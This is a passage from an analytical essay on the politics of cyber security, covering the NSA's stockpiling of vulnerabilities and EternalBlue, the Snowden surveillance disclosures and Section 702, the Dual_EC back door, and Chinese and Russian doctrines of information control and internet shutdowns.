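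The long lifespan is also disputed. Logan Brown, whose company sells zero-days, told Motherboard that they last about a year on average (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). A few exploits in the RAND study support him. The group had bought nine from outsiders, and the seven that became public lasted less than a year and a half on average. Flaws that an agency buys may therefore last a much shorter time than those it finds itself.

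More basically, the RAND study counted only flaws that became public, so it undercounts discoveries by rival states and criminal gangs, which usually keep them quiet. It also counts discoveries by the many people who report flaws and get them repaired, which overstates the danger from enemies. The equities board needs to know how often an enemy finds and uses a flaw while the United States is keeping it secret, and neither study measured that.

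Ablon and Bogart explain why a low rate of rediscovery might justify keeping flaws secret. If software is full of flaws, repairing one protects people very little, because an attacker will find another. If flaws are rare and hard to find, an attacker is unlikely to find the same one. Either way, an agency loses little by keeping the flaw secret. The counterargument is that even a small chance of rediscovery can still be too large when hundreds of millions of people use the software. This counterargument is persuasive for a flaw in Windows, but much less so for one in a radio that only a foreign army uses.

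### EternalBlue and WannaCry

An enemy can steal knowledge of a flaw instead of finding the flaw independently. The vulnerability researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed for a RAND study, published in March 2017, did not believe that a leak or a customer's use had exposed any of their exploits. One of the NSA's best exploits appeared on the internet the following month.

EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a machine without its owner clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years and gathered extraordinary intelligence. Some of them had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

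In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the group published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. Ransomware called WannaCry began using it to spread on 12 May and reached more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries within days. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. Victims paid about $150,000 in ransom, and one estimate put the damage at $4 billion.

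Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, stopped the outbreak from his home. He noticed the malware tried to contact an unregistered web address, and registered the address to study the traffic. WannaCry turned out to shut itself down whenever it could reach that address.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He had an interest in blaming the NSA, since the flaw was in Microsoft's code. Hospitals and companies had also had two months to install the patch. But if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, far fewer machines would have been unpatched by 2017. The agency's silence probably made the attack much larger, though it did not cause it. The leaked exploit, EternalBlue, also helped NotPetya spread six weeks later.

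An enemy had obtained such tools even before the leak. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of NSA tools in March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have copied them from an American attack it had observed. An agency has to use an exploit to benefit from it, but each use gives the target a chance to learn how it works.

Herr and colleagues report that only one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak had already been discovered independently. They warn against generalising from so few cases, but the other four suggest that good security inside the NSA mattered at least as much as the rate of rediscovery.

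### What offence and defence cost

Reuters reported in 2017 that about 90 per cent of federal spending on cyber programmes went on offence. The NSA's departing deputy director, Rick Ledgett, confirmed the figure and agreed that it was lopsided. But the figure includes listening to foreign communications as well as preparing to disable infrastructure. Most of the NSA's work is listening, so the figure is misleading if "offence" is taken to mean destruction.

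Published budgets look more balanced. For the 2025 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked for $14.5 billion for cyberspace activities, and the White House asked for about $13 billion for cyber security in civilian departments. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian defender, was to receive about $3 billion. Much of the Pentagon's money protects its own networks, while the classified intelligence budget appears in neither total. Private companies also pay for most of their own defence. No public figures allow a proper comparison, but recent decisions have favoured offence. In 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for offensive cyber operations while the administration was cutting the civilian agency.

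Individual cyber weapons are cheap by military standards. RAND estimated that the armed forces would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five of them working, or $5 million to $15 million a year for each weapon. Part of the money replaces weapons that stop working as manufacturers change their software. Minor updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems, so an attack on a power station may stay usable for longer than an attack on a phone.

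### Over-classification

Intelligence agencies classify information to protect their sources. If the NSA warns a bank about a planned attack, the attackers may work out how it knew. Officials can lose their careers for releasing too much but rarely face consequences for withholding a useful warning. Agencies therefore tend to classify more than they need, and critics of military and intelligence control argue that this has left companies and the public poorly informed about threats to their own systems. In 2011 Michael Hayden, who had led both the NSA and the CIA, complained that information about cyber threats was overprotected. He found it easier to learn about physical threats than cyber threats from American agencies.

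WannaCry is a poor example of over-classification, though some critics cite it as one, because the NSA kept EternalBlue secret in order to use it, and no declassification rule would have changed that. A better example is a warning that an agency wants recipients to act on but sends in a form that only people with a clearance may read. A small water company may have no employee who is allowed to read it.

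Agencies have become more open since Hayden complained. Cyber Command started posting samples of foreign malware on a public website in 2018, and American agencies published detailed advice on Volt Typhoon. These releases help defenders, but they reveal only what foreign hackers do. The public still learns very little about American operations, so it cannot judge whether they work.

### The case for offence

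The best argument for letting spies attack foreign networks is that they sometimes learn what an enemy is about to do. In 2014 Dutch intelligence officers broke into the network of a Russian hacking group and watched its members through a security camera. According to Dutch press reports, the officers warned the Americans about an intrusion at the State Department while it was under way, and the defenders fought it off. Fixing the State Department's own systems would not have produced that warning.

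Disruption can also hinder attackers, since a gang that loses its servers has to rebuild them and its members may start to suspect one another. But the results so far have been modest. In 2020 Cyber Command interfered with TrickBot, a large criminal botnet, and Microsoft attacked it separately through the courts, but the botnet's operators were soon infecting computers again. Supporters of defend forward reply that it was never meant to win a single decisive victory, and that constant pressure leaves attackers less time to attack. That is plausible, but the record would look much the same if attackers were simply making little effort, and the evidence that could distinguish the two explanations is mostly classified.

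Neither argument justifies keeping every flaw. According to Ablon and Bogart, many offensive operations, perhaps most, rely on publicly known flaws that the target has failed to repair. Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, told a conference in 2016 that there were usually easier ways into a network than a zero-day, such as stolen passwords. An agency could therefore report more of the flaws it finds and still keep much of its access.

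Disrupting hackers' operations does not always require the military. In December 2023, with a judge's permission, the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of American home and office routers to break up a botnet that Volt Typhoon had been using to hide its traffic. The Justice Department announced the operation the following month.

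## Legitimacy: the Snowden disclosures and the backlash

A court had also approved the NSA's most disputed surveillance programme, the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, but it did so in secret. The Guardian revealed the programme on 5 June 2013. The newspaper's source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had copied a large number of classified documents. Over the next few months, newspapers used the documents to describe how internet companies handed over customers' messages and how the NSA tried to weaken encryption.

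People arguing about these programmes often confuse legality, effectiveness and legitimacy. A programme is legal if statutes and the constitution permit it, and effective if it achieves its purpose well enough to justify its costs. Its legitimacy depends on whether the people living under it can know its rules, argue about them and change them through their representatives. A secret programme can therefore be legal and effective but still illegitimate, and voters can knowingly approve a programme that doesn't work.

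### Everyone's telephone records

From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally heard only the government's lawyers, ordered certain phone companies to give the NSA nearly all their call records every day. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 75 contacts, a single search could return more than 420,000 numbers.

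The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent bipartisan agency, examined the programme with access to classified files. In its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), three of the five members concluded that the programme was illegal. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain existing business records that were relevant to an investigation. But the phone records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and the majority could not see how the whole country's calls could be "relevant". The phone companies also had to supply new records each day, and to send them to the NSA rather than the FBI. The other two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and would have kept the programme with tighter rules.

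The board found that the programme had shown "minimal value" against terrorism. It could not identify any threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In one case they had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, had told Congress in June 2013 that surveillance had helped disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots. By October he had conceded that the phone records accounted for only one or two of them.

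The programme did worst on legitimacy. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." He later apologised. Nobody could have learned of the programme from the text of Section 215, so voters could not hold their representatives responsible for it, although defenders pointed out that Congress had renewed the section twice while the programme was running. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the government had persuaded an audience of judges and selected legislators to accept an exceptional measure, and had kept the measure secret from everyone else.

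### PRISM

PRISM operated under Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It let agencies target foreigners outside the United States under general rules that a court approved every year, without a separate court order for each target. Under PRISM, the government gives an internet company a "selector", such as an e-mail address, and the company must hand over the messages sent to or from it. In a second method, called upstream collection, telecommunications companies help the NSA pick out messages as they cross the main internet cables. In 2013 upstream collection also caught messages between other people that mentioned a target's address, a practice the NSA ended in 2017.

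The agencies may not use either method to target Americans. But if an American writes to a target, the agencies get that message too, and officials can later search the collected messages for the American's name without a warrant.

PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) was much more favourable to this system. All five board members agreed that the programme's core was lawful and valuable. Congress had debated the law in public, and the law's text described the programme's basic structure. The agencies targeted particular foreigners rather than collecting everybody's records. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on information from the programme, and the board found that it had played a key role in disrupting specific plots. The board's concerns were about Americans' messages. The government could not estimate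 how many it was collecting, and the board thought that this and the searches brought the programme close to the limit of what the constitution allows.

Courts still disagree about whether the searches require a warrant. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials need no warrant to read what the government already lawfully holds, and that the surveillance court has repeatedly refused to treat a search as a separate constitutional event. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that such searches generally require a warrant.

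### Counter-terrorism or cyber security?

A year before the disclosures, *Securing Freedom* (Hart, 2012) argued that describing internet risks as threats to national security legitimizes more surveillance. The disclosed programmes only partly support this, because officials justified the collection of phone records by the threat of terrorism alone.

Officials at first said little about one use of Section 702, hunting hackers. emptywheel's *In Advance of USA Freedom and CISA Fights, PCLOB Pretends Section 702* (2014), a post on a surveillance blog, accused the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) of ignoring the law's cyber function. In 2015 the New York Times and ProPublica reported that since 2012 the Justice Department had let the NSA search internet traffic without warrants for signs of foreign hacking. Officials now cite this use openly. AP's *A key US government surveillance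 program is set to expire* (2026) lists insight into ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure among the benefits they claim for Section 702.

### Bullrun and Dual_EC

In September 2013 the Guardian, the New York Times and ProPublica described Bullrun, an NSA programme to defeat encryption. The agency stole keys, persuaded companies to build weaknesses into their products and tried to influence technical standards. A project that funded part of this work had a budget of about $250 million a year. The office of the director of national intelligence replied that terrorists, cybercriminals and human traffickers use encryption to hide their activities. But banks and hospitals rely on the same encryption, so Bullrun was another case of the cyber-security dilemma.

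The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, included the method in a standard in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The generator follows three steps:

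1. It starts with a secret number, s.
2. It multiplies Q by s and releases most of the x-coordinate of the result as its random output.
3. It multiplies P by s, and the x-coordinate of that result becomes the next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. From the output, that person can recover the point sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, which a computer can do quickly. Multiplying sQ by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. Since sP contains the next secret number, that person can then predict every later output.

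Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, pointed this out in August 2007. They didn't claim that anyone had d, and nobody has publicly proved that the NSA does. But the circumstantial evidence is strong. The points came from the NSA, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency's continued support for the method after 2007 had been "regrettable".

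If Dual_EC had a back door, other people could use it too. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC. Researchers worked out that in 2012 intruders had replaced Juniper's Q with a point of their own, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic. The intruders didn't need to discover the NSA's secret, because the design let them substitute one they knew.

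NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC in September 2013 and began removing it from the standard in April 2014. Outside experts who reviewed NIST's work urged it to hire more cryptographers so that it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary. Distrust of the NSA lasted for years. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization declined to approve two of the agency's encryption methods after delegates from several allied countries raised its record. NIST has since recovered much of its standing by working more openly. Cryptographers from around the world entered its public competition for algorithms that could withstand quantum computers, and it published the first resulting standards in 2024.

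### What changed after 2013

In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the bulk collection of phone records. In June Congress banned the practice by passing the USA FREEDOM Act. Under the Act, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those within two steps of a suspect's number. The Act also let the surveillance court hear independent lawyers on new legal questions.

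The replacement programme did not last either. In 2018 the NSA deleted everything it had collected under the new system, after finding that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. PCLOB reported in 2020 that the agency then halted the programme after weighing its intelligence value against its costs and the problems with the data. The legal authority for the programme expired that March. The agency's own decision to stop supports the board's original doubts about whether the records were worth collecting.

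Europe responded through the courts. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could read it. In October 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement that thousands of companies used to transfer data to the United States. The court held that giving authorities general access to the content of people's messages violates the essence of the right to privacy. In 2020 it struck down the replacement, partly because of Section 702. A third arrangement, from 2023, survived its first challenge in a lower EU court in 2025. It relies partly on American oversight bodies such as PCLOB, which lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed its three Democratic members.

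Technology companies probably changed more than Congress did. Google encrypted the links between its data centres, which the NSA and GCHQ had reportedly tapped. In September 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones in a way that even Apple could not undo, and by April 2016 WhatsApp had done the same for the messages of a billion people. Some of these plans predated the disclosures, but companies now had a new commercial reason to hurry, since foreign customers might otherwise go elsewhere.

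Clapper complained in 2016 that Snowden had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. Encryption makes surveillance harder, but it also protects users against thieves and foreign spies. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies, U.S. officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

### Section 702 expires, but collection continues

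Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and again in April 2024, after the surveillance court documented thousands of improper FBI searches, some about racial justice protesters and people linked to the Capitol riot. The 2024 law tightened the FBI's rules but also let the government compel help from a much wider range of companies, as Goitein (2026), a critic at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Senate.

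Section 702 was then due to expire on 20 April 2026, and Congress postponed the date twice. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the House voted 235 to 191 on 29 April to renew it until 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. The House then rejected a short extension 218 to 198, and the law expired on 12 June. Privacy was part of the reason, but Democrats also objected to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence.

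Surveillance continued nonetheless. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved a one-year order in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally have to show a court probable cause to believe that each target was an agent of a foreign power.

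Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, had warned that a lapse of even a few weeks could be fatal. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, called the risk avoidable and therefore irresponsible, but said in KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) that it was clearly not "a horrific risk". In November Jay Clayton, the new intelligence director, testified that the number of communications collected had not fallen substantially. Because the court order is still in force, this shows little about how much the agencies would lose without Section 702.

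In late November Congress was still debating whether to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill. Wyden and other reformers want the FBI to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the bureau's published count of such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Supporters of renewal can fairly cite this as progress, but the count may be incomplete. An opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, describes an unpublished court ruling that criticised agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search.

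### Did people censor themselves?

PCLOB expected the phone programme to have a chilling effect, meaning that people would give up lawful activity for fear of the consequences. It argued that advocacy groups, journalists and their sources had less reason to trust that their contacts would stay private, but it did not measure the effect. Two studies tried to measure something similar by comparing what people read and searched for before and after June 2013.

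Legal scholar Jonathon Penney's 2016 paper *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising before June 2013, but then dropped suddenly, by roughly 20 to 30 per cent depending on the calculation, and continued to decline. Penney found no comparable break in other groups of articles, which makes a general fall in Wikipedia's traffic a less likely explanation.

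The timing is a weakness, though, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 sent people looking for information about terrorism, so some decline by the summer was likely anyway. Conflict in Gaza had produced a large peak in views of the Hamas article in late 2012, and Penney repeated the analysis without that article. His data were totals for each article, so they cannot show who stopped reading or why.

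*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, which Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker first released in 2014, compares the popularity of 282 Google search terms before and after the disclosures, at first in 11 countries and later in 41. Marthews and Tucker asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. Searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government became less common. In the early version, they estimated the fall at about 2.2 points on Google's 0-to-100 index. Outside the United States, people also made fewer searches on embarrassing personal matters.

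That effect is small, and it can't be converted into a number of abandoned searches because Google's index shows only relative popularity. Comparing sensitive terms with harmless ones helps rule out seasonal changes in internet use. The two studies are fairly good evidence that some people became more cautious, but poor evidence of how many did or for how long. They measure the effect of learning about surveillance, and people who don't know about a programme can't be deterred by it. An official could therefore use these results to argue for secrecy, though secrecy would protect people's freedom to read only by denying them the chance to object.

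### Did the backlash desecuritize cyberspace?

Some of what followed 2013 does look like desecuritization. Congress openly debated powers it had previously discussed mostly behind closed doors, and it abolished one of them. The government now publishes yearly surveillance figures. In 2026 legislators heard warnings that people might die if Section 702 expired, but they let it expire. Such warnings would have been very hard to resist in the years after 11 September.

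But surveillance under Section 702 grew, with the government reporting about 89,000 targets in 2013 and almost 350,000 in 2025. The language of survival also returned whenever the law came up for renewal. The House Intelligence Committee's Republican majority called Section 702 "America's most critical national security tool" in the full title of its 2023 report, *FISA Reauthorization*. Public interest faded too. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* suggests that 2013 was probably the last time the subject was part of the national conversation.

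The agencies argue that the disclosures did great harm. Clapper called Snowden's theft of intelligence the most damaging in American history, and the House Intelligence Committee said in 2016 that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Some harm is very likely, because targets who learn how an agency listens can change their habits. But the detailed assessments are classified, so outsiders cannot judge how much collection the agencies lost, or how much of the loss was due to the disclosures rather than the spread of encryption, which was already under way. The agencies' argument is also much weaker for the phone records than for operations against foreign governments, because PCLOB found that the records had little value.

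Most of the public dispute was about spying on citizens in the name of counter-terrorism, and little of it concerned the claim that computer attacks threatened the country's survival. Cyber Command kept expanding. Six months after the USA FREEDOM Act, Congress passed a law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government. Privacy groups had opposed it as another surveillance law, but the Senate had approved its version by 74 votes to 21.

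## Information security and cyber sovereignty in China and Russia

The American dispute was about when a government may read people's messages. Chinese and Russian officials also claim the right to decide which messages people may receive, and they treat both matters as "information security", a term that covers hostile content as well as hostile code. In the usual Western sense, a network is secure if outsiders cannot break into it, alter its data or stop it working. Chinese and Russian officials may still regard such a network as a threat if it carries an article they consider destabilising.

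The referent object, meaning the thing to be protected, changes as a result. American speakers first described a threat to networks, then to the power stations and banks that depend on them, and then to the survival of the state. In China and Russia, information security directly protects the political order, including the government's authority and what citizens believe, so a newspaper or a person who shares a true story can count as an attacker.

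Cyber sovereignty is the claim that a state may control the networks and content within its borders. Part of this is uncontroversial, since every government applies its laws to computers on its territory. The dispute is over content, and over whether other countries may object when a government silences its critics.

### Russia's doctrines of 2000 and 2016

President Vladimir Putin approved the *Information Security Doctrine of the Russian Federation* on 9 September 2000, four months after taking office. It lists malicious programs, attacks on passwords and electronic eavesdropping as threats, along with the "depreciation of spiritual values" and illegal ways of influencing public consciousness.

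The document promised to guarantee the prohibition of censorship and listed excessive restrictions on information among the threats. But it also called for stronger state media and described state control over the information market as insufficient, so both opponents and supporters of censorship could have cited it.

The new *Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation*, which Putin signed on 5 December 2016, is less ambivalent. It still protects infrastructure and the constitutional right to receive information, but its list of national interests no longer mentions a ban on censorship. It accuses foreign intelligence services of using human rights groups, among others, to destabilise countries, and foreign media of biased reporting on Russian policy. It also describes growing "information pressure" on young Russians that aims to erode traditional values, and calls for a national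 system to manage the Russian part of the internet. Pynnöniemi, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reads it as portraying Russia as a besieged fortress.

Treating the erosion of values as a security threat is securitization, but mostly not hypersecuritization, because the erosion is slow and no single event would mark it. That also makes the claim that values are under threat very hard to disprove. A government can eventually show that it has repaired a power grid, but it cannot show that young people's values are safe.

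### How the 2019 law filters traffic

In May 2019 Putin signed the "sovereign internet" law, which took effect that November. Officials said that foreign powers might disconnect Russia from the global internet, so the country had to be able to run its own part alone. Until then, Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, had kept a list of banned sites, and each internet provider had to block them. As Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) explains, the law put state-controlled equipment inside the providers' own networks. The equipment is known as TSPU, from the Russian for "technical means of countering threats". It works roughly like this:

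1. A user opens a website or an app, and the traffic passes through a TSPU device on the provider's network.
2. The device examines the traffic itself as well as its destination, a technique called deep packet inspection. It often cannot read an encrypted message, but it can recognise the pattern of a particular app or of a virtual private network (VPN), a service people use to get around blocks.
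3. It compares what it finds with rules that Roskomnadzor sets centrally.
4. It lets the traffic through, slows it down or breaks the connection. The user may see only a message that the connection has timed out.

Providers cannot change the rules, and courts fine those that let traffic bypass the devices. Roskomnadzor can also block sites that do not appear on its public list, so users often cannot tell censorship from a technical fault. The Anti-Corruption Foundation, a Russian opposition group, contrasts these thousands of filters with China's Great Firewall, which it describes as a single national choke point.

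According to Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026), Roskomnadzor tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018 by blacklisting millions of internet addresses, many of which belonged to Amazon and other large companies, and then gave up. The new equipment, by contrast, can single out Telegram's traffic. Roskomnadzor began to block voice calls on the app in August 2025, was fully restricting it in southern regions by October, and announced tighter restrictions in February 2026.

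There is much less evidence that the law protects the network. The authorities have held at least seven drills since 2019 to test whether the Russian internet could withstand outside interference, but Human Rights Watch found that they had not disclosed the results. The filters can also cause failures. In January 2025 users across Russia briefly lost access to state websites and Google services, and a specialist told Human Rights Watch that service returned once traffic bypassed the filters. Central filtering therefore added a weakness in terms of ordinary computer security, which includes keeping systems available.

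### The shutdowns of 2025 and 2026

Russian authorities have also switched off mobile internet altogether. *Mobile Internet Switched Off across Russia Almost 12,000 Times in 2025* (Goble, 2026) cites a monitoring project that counted 68 shutdowns in May 2025 and nearly 2,000 in August. Access Now (2026), an international digital rights group, counted only 29 in all of Eastern Europe and Central Asia that year. The two clearly define a shutdown differently, and the monitoring project presumably counted each local interruption separately.

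Officials usually justify the shutdowns by citing Ukrainian drones, and this justification has some basis. According to CNews' *Власти разрабатывают единые понятные правила, по которым сайты попадут в «белый список»* (2026), Russians have increasingly found Russian SIM cards in downed drones since 2024. The drones use the mobile network to send back their position and video. Mediazona objects that the shutdowns have reached regions far from the front and that strikes have continued in the south. Neither point is decisive, because Ukrainian drones have flown as far as Tyumen in Siberia, and nobody has published an estimate of how many strikes would have succeeded without the shutdowns.

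The rule changes are better evidence that the purpose has widened. In February 2026 the Russian parliament passed a bill that lets the FSB, the domestic security service, order shutdowns of mobile connections. Mediazona reports that legislators changed the FSB's "requests" to "demands" between readings and removed the requirement of a security threat. In October the authorities announced three days of restrictions in central Moscow to protect foreign delegations at two international meetings, according to UNN's *Due to Putin's summit with foreign leaders in Moscow* (2026).

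Ordinary censorship blocks only what officials have banned, but during a shutdown only services on a government "whitelist" are supposed to work. The list grew from 57 sites in September 2025 to more than 900 services by November 2026, when the digital minister said it was close to its technical limit, as reported in Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026). A service needs the backing of a federal body, must satisfy the security agencies and must keep all its computing in Russia. Banks that refused to install the FSB's interception equipment were left off, Mediazona reports.

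In March 2026 the Russian state cut off mobile internet in central Moscow for almost three weeks in the name of security. People struggled to use cash machines, pay by card or order taxis, and businesses lost an estimated one billion roubles a day, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The disruption resembled the opening of many cyber-doom scenarios and lasted far longer than the bank outages in Estonia.

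### China's Cybersecurity Law and its regulator

On 27 February 2014 Xi Jinping chaired the first meeting of a Communist Party group on cyber security and "informatization", the spread of digital technology through the economy and government. He told the group that there was no national security without cyber security and no modernization without informatization. Foreign writers often quote only the first half. The second half helps explain why China filters the global internet rather than disconnecting from it, since the party also wants the economic growth the internet brings.

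China's legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, and it took effect on 1 June 2017. Its first article names "cyberspace sovereignty" alongside national security. The law defines cyber security in technical terms that most Western engineers could accept, as keeping networks reliable and their data intact, confidential and available. But Article 12 forbids using networks to incite subversion or separatism, or to spread false information that disrupts the economic or social order. Network operators must check users' identities, remove banned content and assist the police and state security. Operators of critical infrastructure must store personal and other important data in mainland China.

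The law also allows officials to restrict communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with approval from the central government. Officials had already done this before the law existed, when they cut off most of Xinjiang's internet access for ten months after deadly riots there in July 2009.

The latest amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It states that cyber security work follows the Communist Party's leadership, adds an article on artificial intelligence and raises the highest fines to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The same maximum applies to operators whose security failures cripple critical infrastructure and to those that fail to remove banned content, with especially serious consequences.

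The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces much of this system. It is both a government agency and the office of a party commission led by Xi, which replaced the 2014 group. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for mishandling personal data. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron, citing security risks. In September 2025 it began a two-month campaign against online posts that stirred up hostility or excessive pessimism. In the United States, separate agencies would handle the data and chip cases, and the constitution would prevent any of them from running such a campaign.

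### The dispute at the United Nations

Russia introduced the first UN resolution on information security in 1998. Western governments suspected that it wanted to restrain American military technology and win approval for controls on speech. Later proposals strengthened the suspicion about speech. In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, all members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group, proposed a code of conduct. It asked states to cooperate in curbing information that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability, or their "spiritual and cultural environment".

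The group's members sent a revised code in January 2015 that limited this duty to information that incites terrorism, separatism, extremism or ethnic and religious hatred. It also recognised that people's rights apply online. This was a real concession, but the code let each government define "extremism". The General Assembly adopted neither version.

UN expert groups made more progress on cyberattacks than on online content. In 2013 a group that included American, Chinese and Russian experts agreed that international law and state sovereignty apply to states' use of computer networks. A 2015 report added voluntary norms, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Talks collapsed in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. A working group open to all UN members later took up the subject. It adopted substantive final reports by consensus in March 2021 and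 July 2025, although Komaitis (2026) writes in *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age* that it repeatedly failed to agree on them. The reports did not settle how international law applies in practice or who would enforce it.

Russia had more success with a treaty on cybercrime. It had refused to join the Council of Europe's 2001 convention, partly because that treaty lets investigators obtain some data stored abroad without asking the host country's government. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to begin work on an alternative. Western governments took part in the negotiations and kept out most of the speech offences that Russia and others wanted. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 24 December 2024. More than 60 countries, including China, Russia and Britain, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States was not among them. Forty countries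 must ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

Most of the crimes it defines, such as hacking, online fraud and child abuse images, are uncontroversial. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, object mainly to its rules on sharing evidence, which cover any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, even one committed without a computer. Russian senators proposed such an offence in November 2026. According to The Irish Times' *Russia to criminalise sharing information about Ukrainian strikes* (2026), people could face up to five years in prison for sharing information about the aftermath of Ukrainian attacks.

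Supporters reply that the treaty forbids reading it as permission to suppress human rights, and that a country may refuse a request meant to punish someone's political opinions. These safeguards should work if a government wants to use them, but they offer little protection to a Russian exile in a country whose government is friendly to Moscow.

### Did Western threat talk legitimize these doctrines?

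Russian officials have often pointed to American policy. The 2000 doctrine listed other countries' "information war concepts" as a threat, two years after the American director of central intelligence warned senators of the same danger. The 2019 law's sponsors wrote that they were responding to the aggressive character of the new US cyber strategy. Their fear of disconnection had some basis, because US Cyber Command had cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access a month before they introduced the bill.

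The Snowden disclosures gave both governments another argument for cyber sovereignty. Lacy and Prince describe Russia's 2014 law requiring technology companies to store users' data in the country as a response to NSA surveillance. They also note that the Russian regulator had complained that Google, Facebook and Twitter did not block content it considered illegal. China reduced its dependence on American equipment. Reuters reported in 2015 that the network company Cisco had 60 products on a central government purchasing list in 2012 and none in 2014.

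But controls on content are older than these arguments. The Soviet Union jammed foreign radio stations and restricted access to photocopiers. *Russia's New Information Security Doctrine*, a critical commentary on the 2016 doctrine, compares that doctrine with the Soviet habit of subordinating civilian technology to security. In 1997 China's police ministry issued internet rules that banned both hacking and calls to overthrow the government. In April 2013, two months before the first Snowden story, an internal party paper known as Document No. 9 warned against Western political ideas and demanded tighter control of the internet. Russia introduced its national blacklist of websites after mass protests against Putin in 2011 and 2012, and the blacklist's sponsors justified it as child protection.

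Domestic politics therefore better explains censorship, while American words and actions better explain China and Russia's concern with foreign equipment and with surviving disconnection. Western warnings about cyber threats probably did more to help the two governments defend their policies abroad than to bring those policies about. Western governments have since weakened their own objections by treating some content as a security threat. For example, the European Union banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022. The broadcasters could challenge the ban before independent judges, as RT France did, but other governments can cite the ban without allowing such challenges.

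### An audience that cannot refuse

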